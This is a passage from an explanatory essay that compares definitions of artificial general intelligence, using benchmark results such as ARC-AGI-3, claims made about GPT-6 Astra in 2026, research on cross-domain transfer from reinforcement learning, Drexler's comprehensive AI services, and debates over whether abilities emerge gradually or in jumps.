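GPT-5 looks much more like B than like A, with very uneven scores that the average conceals. A would be a mediocre assistant at everything. B might do brilliant work on any problem that fits into one session but be unable to take over a project from a colleague, because it retains nothing from one day to the next. Most jobs draw on several abilities at once, so a zero in one domain can make a system fail at a task it could easily handle with its abilities in the other nine.

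Judging a system by its lowest score instead of its average would be too strict. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. They work around the missing sense with hearing, touch, memory and tools. The average takes off at most ten points for blindness, which seems more reasonable. Whether a gap should disqualify a system depends on how well its other abilities can make up for it, which neither the average nor the lowest score measures.

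The two rules agree at exactly 100, because a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 in every domain. A shortfall in any domain therefore keeps a system below the official threshold in *A Definition of AGI*. Averaging starts to matter if someone treats 90 as close enough, because a system could reach 90 with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term memory.

Jagged profiles also challenge the assumption that AI will move in a line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" AI for systems that are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others, and according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, she uses this category to criticise that assumption. By the time B's developers raised its weakest domain to the human standard, its strongest might be far beyond any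 human. In that case, B would become AGI and come close to superintelligence at about the same time.

### Whether one factor explains the scores

Psychologists study generality in another way, by measuring how closely scores on different tests correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, influenced performance on all of them. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

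He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, mainly because the newer benchmarks did not exist for the early models and companies stop reporting the older ones. His main analysis therefore covers the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. He then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of the five scores that captures the most variation between models. That mix would explain 100% of the variation if a single number per model were enough to reconstruct all five of its scores, and about 20% if the tests were unrelated and there were many models.

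It explained 90%. For human test-takers the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

Some of that is an effect of time, because newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies go up together in the same way, since both increase with age. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a trend line for each benchmark and kept only the difference between each model's score and the score expected for its release date. The single factor still explained 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive. So a model that was better at programming than expected for its release date was usually better than expected at science as well.

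The evidence for the "fall" in his title is weaker. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released over the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise, for instance by training some models to reason at length before answering. But each of these groups had only seven models, and the most recent group had four, which he acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. A second factor was not statistically significant in any of the analyses where he could test it.

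Krakauer also finds that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and he reads this as a trade-off in which models gain at one kind of task at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. All five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests whose remaining scores vary about equally, the average correlation will be about −0.25 whether or not there is a trade-off, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated, competition mathematics with PhD-level science and school arithmetic with programming, may reflect some real structure, but the prevalence of negative correlations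 is not evidence of it.

Krakauer thinks that a claim about approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. That seems wrong, because the correlations describe how models differ from one another, not the range of abilities any one model has. If every model scores zero for long-term memory, the analysis can't detect the gap because the scores don't differ. A group of weak models would have a perfect general factor if their scores on all the tests rose and fell together. His results do support the claim that the abilities measured by these five tests have tended to improve together.

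### The argument that language models already qualify

In 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that current large language models are already AGI. They are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Erika Johnson, writing about their essay for the university, reports that they require AGI to perform well in each of a broad range of areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

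Much of their case is about what general intelligence doesn't require. They argue that it can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. Nor, in their view, does it have to work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. They also say it doesn't need a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and he was no less intelligent for it. Models sometimes generate falsehoods that sound confident, but people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent.

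They sort the positive evidence into three tiers. The first covers literacy and ordinary conversation, for which they can point to an experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third, since so few people reach it. AI has since made some progress on the third tier too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

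The argument rests on comparing a model with one person at a time. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This comparison can even address the zero for memory storage, because people with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, and we don't say they have lost their general intelligence. But most of them need help to hold down a job, so a definition that counts them as generally intelligent can't also be a test of who could replace a worker.

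Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, rejects the essay's conclusion. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he objects that performance on individual, often well-known tasks is not the same as general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues reach their result by changing what AGI has historically meant. He has a point about the history, since Gubrud's original 1997 definition described machines that could take over wherever industry or the military needed a human mind. Chen and colleagues set economic standards aside because they see profit and efficiency as things intelligence may produce, not as what it is. Their reason is respectable, but it leaves them with a different concept from Gubrud's.

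*Nature* also printed a reply, *AI and the human mind*, in which Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, so we have no reason to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't fully account for. No computer program could meet that condition, even if it outperformed people at every task, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. Knowing that a network produces text one fragment at a time also doesn't explain how it solves a particular equation, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a chess player found a move.

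A third criticism is more serious. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which now includes a reply to Chen and colleagues, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out that a series of tests is only as good as the tests in it. A model may fail a benchmark because it lacks an ability or because its training never covered the subject, and it may pass because the answers were in its training data. The score alone doesn't show which. An olympiad medal is weaker evidence of ability if the model was trained on very similar problems. To show that this is a practical concern, they cite ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark built to resist memorisation, on which systems that had mastered its predecessor scored in the low single digits. The obvious way to answer this criticism is to give a model tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen.

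### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said Astra had reached AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he also promised 400,000 more processors in the post, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

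Huang had already declared AGI achieved at least once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, according to Fortune (2026), and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever. Few AI researchers would accept that standard. A program could meet it with one lucky product and fail at nearly everything else people do.

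Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. He called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also agreed, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that what counts as AGI is still unsettled.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test when he made his September claim. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It concludes that there is no generally accepted test, and that nobody has directly measured Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. The available scores vary widely. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems,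 and got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't comparable with one another, because 40% on a very hard test can be better than most professionals would manage. None of them is the percentile among skilled adults that the grid of levels requires.

The society also asks which system deserves the credit. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The society notes that the proof is still subject to independent scrutiny. Generality is a property of a single system, so a company may have very broad abilities spread over several systems without any one of them being general.

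The most informative test was ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's puzzles. It consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Because the games are new and draw on very little outside knowledge, the test partly addresses the complaint about exposure. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two sets of scores for the same model.

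| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long sessions. Astra did better with this adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

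This caused some confusion in the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold improvement. OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness understated what Sol could do, and had tripled Sol's score by letting it retain its reasoning.

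The standard harness gives a fairer score for ranking companies' models, since every model gets the same interface, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players also kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless expects that a future AGI should be able to win with only the notes. The size of the gap between the two scores also suggests that the model alone still struggles to retain what it has just learned, and that fairly generic software can compensate for this, at least within a single game.

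To compare models with people, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Excluding players who gave up makes people look better in the comparison. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

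The result is directly relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but it accounts only for experience gained inside the game. His definition also counts prior experience, and Astra had far more training than any human player. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

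Marcus answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and that this was an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus referred instead to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester replies that Marcus co-wrote the ten-domain definition, and that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Both complaints are fair, since Huang gave his readers nothing to check and Marcus already had a published definition with a scoring system. A full set of ten-domain scores for Astra would be more useful for judging his disagreement with Huang than a harder list of tasks.

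### Which verdict follows from which definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the grid of levels, the ten domains and Chollet's approach, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The part of that result based on Chollet's approach is now out of date, because it relied on a best competition score of 24% on an earlier set of ARC puzzles. The verdicts below use evidence from late 2026.

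| What AGI requires | Whose standard | Verdict on the best public models |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, with no fixed level of skill | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, since 2023 |
| The flexible competence of an individual person | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| Building a $1 billion company, however briefly | Fridman's question to Huang | Yes, according to Huang |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | ARC Prize | Met in ARC-AGI-3's games, unproven elsewhere |
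| The median skilled adult's level on most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Open, for want of an agreed list of tasks |
| Full marks in ten cognitive domains | *A Definition of AGI* | No for GPT-5, which had no long-term memory storage |
| Eight of ten demanding tasks | Marcus and Brundage | Not shown |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Not shown |
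| Behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain | Vannacci | No, and no program could pass |

People who reach different verdicts agree on most of the facts, including that Astra is excellent at mathematics and that GPT-5 kept no lasting memories. They disagree about whether to compare a machine with one person or with the whole range of skilled workers, and about whether a serious gap should count against it. Those who compare it with one person and allow for serious gaps conclude that today's models have reached AGI. Someone worried that AGI will cause mass unemployment, or leave a state with no need for its citizens' labour, has reason to compare it with the whole range of skilled workers, since those outcomes depend on machines being able to do nearly all the work that people do.

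If AGI means matching capable humans across most or all cognitive tasks, whether the models of late 2026 qualify depends on whether the standard is "most" or "all". The models are certainly general-purpose, and they may already match capable humans on most self-contained tasks that fit into a single session. Matching them on all tasks would include learning on the job over months, and there is much less evidence that the models can do that.

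Legg, who helped devise the grid, has treated AGI as still to come. His long-standing forecast gives about a 50% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" by 2028. His position may be closer to Brockman's than it sounds, since a person who thinks AGI came in September 2026 and one who gives it even odds of arriving by 2028 may be only a year or two apart on the date.

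## Can improving specialised AI turn it into general AI?

Greater skill at one task doesn't by itself make an AI system more general, as the chess engine Stockfish shows. None of the models that people now call AGI began as a chess program or a protein predictor. Work on better AI might still lead to general AI in four ways. Developers could train a system on more varied material, skills from one field could carry over to others, many specialised systems could work together, or a system specialised in AI research could build a general successor.

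### Training on everything at once

A Go program learns only about Go, while a language model learns from text on almost every subject. Early in training, the language model reduces its errors by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, many of the errors it can still avoid are in predicting words that require knowing a fact, such as the name of a capital city, or working something out, such as the last line of a sum.

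OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was weak general-purpose AI from the start. It could summarise articles, answer factual questions and translate a little French without any training aimed at those tasks, though it did all of them badly. It was trained to predict text, which is a single task only in the sense that answering letters on every subject is a single task for a clerk. Its successors became better at the same tasks and added many more, but at no point did a one-task system become general.

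Some narrow products give developers a reason to train AI on a wide range of subjects. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler uses translation as an example. A translation service only turns one text into another, but deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering could improve it, because people write about all of those subjects. A company that wanted only the best possible translator might therefore end up with a network that knows a great deal about the world. Drexler doesn't find this alarming because, he argues, if developers reward the system only for good and efficient translation, it will apply all that knowledge to translating.

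Research on specialised AI can also produce methods that work elsewhere. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design they tested mainly on translation. Their translator never became a chatbot, but its design made nearly all of today's chatbots possible. A rule that permitted only narrow systems would have allowed this research.

### Does training in one field help in others?

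Since 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. If the skills carried over to other fields, a company could improve a model's legal work by training it only in mathematics.

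Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a model only on mathematics improves its other abilities. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, one by reinforcement learning and two by imitation of a stronger model's worked solutions. All three improved at mathematics on average. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the reinforcement copy's average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%, while the imitating copies' averages fell to 21.1% and 29.0%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning builds on answers the model itself produced. Huan and colleagues found that it changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did.

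Part of the improvement may be superficial. The model's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with reinforcement, but imitation raised it slightly more. Perhaps the original model could already do some of the planning and mainly needed practice at answering in the required form.

Working with a smaller model, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and What to Reward?* that transfer can run in both directions. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming, and its programming improved greatly. They trained another on ordinary chat requests, with a separate model grading the replies, and its mathematics improved nearly as much as if it had been trained on mathematics. Mathematical training also improved open-ended conversation, but chat training improved it far more.

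| Reinforcement training on | Tested on | Before (%) | After (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | PhD-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | Yin and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | Yin and colleagues |
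| Chat | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 61.2 | Yin and colleagues |
| Chat | Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.2 | Yin and colleagues |

Other researchers have found much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement training. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained in and lost 3.19 outside them. A few models strongly affect the second figure, since three lost more than 20 points and one gained 24, but twelve of the 18 got worse outside their fields. Training in mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems, and it gained about 3 points in mathematics and lost nearly 2 elsewhere.

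The results conflict even on particular skills. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematical training made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematical training raised the average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 but worsened performance at programming.

One explanation comes from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which finds that training in one field can draw out knowledge of another that the model already had. Mathematics, programming and science benefit most. A model trained only to predict text has plenty of this untapped knowledge. Huan and Yin and their colleagues started with such models, whereas Hu and colleagues chose models that had already gone through further training and probably had less left to gain. This doesn't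 explain why some skills got worse.

Habits of work may carry over more widely than knowledge. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 363 office tasks involving tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran a formal test of its own work in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. In a second study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), training on 1,700 programming tasks improved a model's results on all six outside programming benchmarks. The researchers concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. Both studies come from the company Surge AI, which built the training tasks,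 and each rests on a single training run. The office study also combined imitation with reinforcement, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

All these experiments started with language models that were already general-purpose. The models mostly transferred knowledge and habits that they could build on because they had already been trained on text. A Go program has no comparable knowledge or habits to build on, so the experiments give no reason to think that it would learn anything else from more training on Go.

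They do weaken Drexler's reassurance about the translator. If training on a few hundred office tasks can make an agent better at fixing software, a company could probably retrain a translator with broad knowledge for other work quickly and cheaply. The translator would stay narrow mainly because its owner chose to keep it that way.

### Many specialists working together

Drexler's main proposal, comprehensive AI services, is a way to get general ability without building a general agent. A service is a task that an AI system performs on request, such as translating a document, recognising speech or searching the internet. Developing a new service also consists of tasks, such as working out what the client wants, proposing a design, building and testing the system, and upgrading it in use. AI can take over these tasks one at a time. Once it has taken over all of them, a client who needs something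 that no existing service covers can ask the collection of services to develop one that does. The range of tasks the collection can perform could then keep growing.

Drexler presents this as general intelligence without AGI because he uses "AGI" to mean a single agent, typically one that can rewrite itself. If AGI is instead defined by the range and level of its abilities, whether the services count as AGI depends on who connects them.

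Suppose a hospital wants AI to run its appointments. An employee might link one service that reads referral letters, another that predicts how long each visit will last and a third that fills in a calendar, then handle any tasks these services don't cover. Much of the generality here comes from the employee. But if the hospital only has to describe what it wants, and other services choose the components, build any that are missing and check the results, the collection is doing what a capable person would do. If it could do the same for most other cognitive work, it would be AGI even though none of its components is. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) lists engineering teams and market economies among the precedents for building broad abilities out of specialists.

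Such a collection would threaten people's jobs as much as a single system with the same abilities. Its effect on human control is harder to judge. Drexler argues that a system that finishes a bounded task and then stops has no need for open-ended goals, such as preserving itself or acquiring resources. That seems right for a translation service but less convincing for a service that coordinates hundreds of others over several months, because that work requires long-range plans. Drexler warned in 2015 that people could build a risky system out of safe components, and he accepts in his later report that AI services could help somebody develop a dangerous agent.

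Drexler thought developers would best achieve broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, but so far companies have mostly trained single models to do many things. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on the firm's tests of building 3D scenes and controlling a robot arm. It also leads a test of scientific research work. Some of what Drexler described does match current practice. For example, companies still largely separate the training of a model from its use, and they sell agents as products.

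### Specialists in AI research

A narrow AI system could produce a general successor if it specialises in AI research. Early systems of this kind searched for better neural network designs. They could do nothing else, and people had to define the range of designs to search, but a design they found could be used in a much broader system.

Drexler argues more generally that AI can gradually automate AI research, because that research consists of human tasks and AI can gradually automate human tasks. This is a form of recursive self-improvement in which no system has to rewrite itself, since each generation of tools only has to help people or other systems build the next. Because of this possibility, *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban AIs from improving AIs.

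The argument doesn't establish how much faster research would go. Suppose programming takes 30% of a research team's time and AI cuts that to nothing. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the team works only about 1.4 times as fast. If its experiments also have to wait for scarce processors, the gain is smaller.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

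The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress stays at its old pace. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace up to then because it includes measurements, but it can't rule out a later acceleration.

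The AI that now helps with this research is hardly specialised. AI laboratories write software with the same general-purpose models that other businesses use. Today, therefore, this research mostly uses general-purpose AI to build better general-purpose AI. A narrow research tool could still contribute, but people would have to supply the abilities it lacked.

### Is an essential ingredient missing?

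Some critics think that language models will not become AGI, however much developers improve them, because they lack something essential. These critics usually name a world model (an internal representation of how the physical world behaves), continual learning (retaining what one learns on the job) or sample efficiency (the ability to learn from few examples). Results from 2026 weaken all three objections, though not equally.

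The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun has argued for years that training on text doesn't give a system an adequate world model. Controlling a robot is a good test of a system's grasp of the physical world. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models attempted ten household and industrial tasks by controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano and got every sum right on an abacus. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 episodes. The models found soft and awkward objects much harder. In 90 attempts, they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

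Language models are quickly getting better at operating real robots. The robotics company XDOF had them control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's Chinese-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could also spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier valid attempts.

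Robotics ability also seems to have improved alongside other abilities. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations of 3D computer models, including a house and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether the model could handle robots. An OpenAI employee then gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by its fifth attempt it had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

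LeCun could fairly reply that these models learn from images as well as text, and that they still can't do the laundry. But a system with no useful model of physical space could hardly have got this far, and one missing an essential ingredient would probably not have doubled its score in two months.

In a 2025 essay on continual learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that nobody would learn the saxophone if each student got one attempt and was then replaced by another who had only written notes on what went wrong. Language models have to learn a job in roughly this way, he argued, because they keep nothing from one session to the next except what someone writes down.

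The humanoid test is very similar. A model practised each task five times, then started afresh for every scored attempt with only the notes and code it had written. Astra's perfect score on the toy piano counts against Patel's argument. Part of the explanation is that a model's notes can include working programs, whereas a student can't gain a physical skill just by reading notes. However, the final score doesn't show how much the practice helped, and five attempts at one task provide much less experience than months in a job. Of the three supposedly missing ingredients, continual learning still has the strongest case for being missing.

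As for sample efficiency, Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer actions than most people, though after far more prior training. Developers can meet machines' need for so much experience by pooling it, as Drexler points out. Developers of a self-driving car, for example, can draw on millions of miles of driving a day. If a system needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, ten thousand copies working in parallel could gather it in a tenth of the time a person would take.

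If present methods turn out to lack a necessary ingredient, they will have to change. They have changed before, for example with the rise of reinforcement learning, and AI systems that help with research may help find the next change.

### Can specialised AI stay specialised and still be useful?

In several fields, general models now do work that once seemed to need specialised ones. The change was quickest in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of the six and fell one point short of a gold medal, but they took up to three days on some.

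A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems on that year's exam within the contestants' time limit of nine hours over two days. They read the questions and wrote the proofs in ordinary English. Google's was a general model with extra training in mathematics. AlphaProof had not been purely specialised either, because Google DeepMind built it from a language model already trained on a large body of text.

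Protein design has moved in the same direction, but not as far. In 2025 OpenAI still used a dedicated protein model, GPT-4b micro (*Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*). In November 2026 it announced that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*).

Specialised models still did part of the work in one of the two laboratory experiments, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网科技, 2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and selected the candidates for testing. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for every target.

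The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised protein designer from 2023, reported a success rate of 19%. The two rates are only roughly comparable because they come from different experiments, but they don't suggest that the general model was better. In a computer-scored comparison with no laboratory work, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. An unreleased OpenAI model did better, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

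GPT-6 was more successful at altering proteins that already worked. In the other experiment, OpenAI redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to their targets. Starting from a protein that already binds is much easier than designing one from scratch.

General models have overtaken specialised ones on at least one robotics ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) places language models first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. It also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, that robots are still slow, and that the most capable systems cost the most to run. A factory that repeats one movement ten thousand times a day may do better with a cheap specialised system.

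Specialised AI can therefore stay specialised and remain useful, especially where a task is well defined and speed or cost matters. Chess players, for example, don't need a chatbot to replace Stockfish. General models can also use specialised ones as tools, as GPT-6.2 in effect did with its protein designs. But people who want better science without AGI now face a trade-off that was much less obvious in 2024, because the best available system in mathematics, and increasingly in robotics, is a general one.

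It is uncertain how much the world would lose by relying on specialised models, because AI companies have spent far more on general models than anyone has spent on specialised ones. The specialised model RFdiffusion, for example, came from a university laboratory. With similar funding, specialised models might have stayed ahead in more fields, so current rankings probably overstate the loss.

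## Do AI abilities arrive gradually or in jumps?

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones in about a year. Changes that fast can look like jumps, but whether they are depends on what people measure. They can measure training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, success on tasks, which is how often it completes them, or effects on the world, which are the changes in people's work and lives from using it. Any of these can change smoothly while another changes abruptly. A learner driver may make slightly fewer mistakes every week, but she fails her test in May and passes it in June, and her days change considerably once she can drive to work.

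### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, and developers can often forecast it before a large training run. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that success on tasks was much less regular. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training compute. Scores for Google's LaMDA followed the same pattern but rose at about five times as much compute.

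In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets four digits out of five scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. More than 92% of the abilities called emergent on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a form of multiple choice with no partial credit.

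The reply explains why the scores jumped, but the jumps still matter to users. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, and exact answers went from rare to common over a fairly small increase in scale. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a researcher with a finer measure could have predicted this change.

Later work found some jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests of knowledge and reasoning, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The threshold remained with scoring rules that gave partial credit.

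An ability can develop gradually inside a network before it suddenly shows in test results. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on a version of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The researchers found that a general method had been forming inside the network well before that, alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy rose only as the memorised answers faded. Such gradual precursors are much easier to find afterwards, when researchers know which ability to look for.

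### How steady gains can look like a sudden arrival

A model's success at a long task can rise quickly even if its accuracy at each step improves steadily. Suppose that one mistake ruins the task and that mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time then completes a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>).

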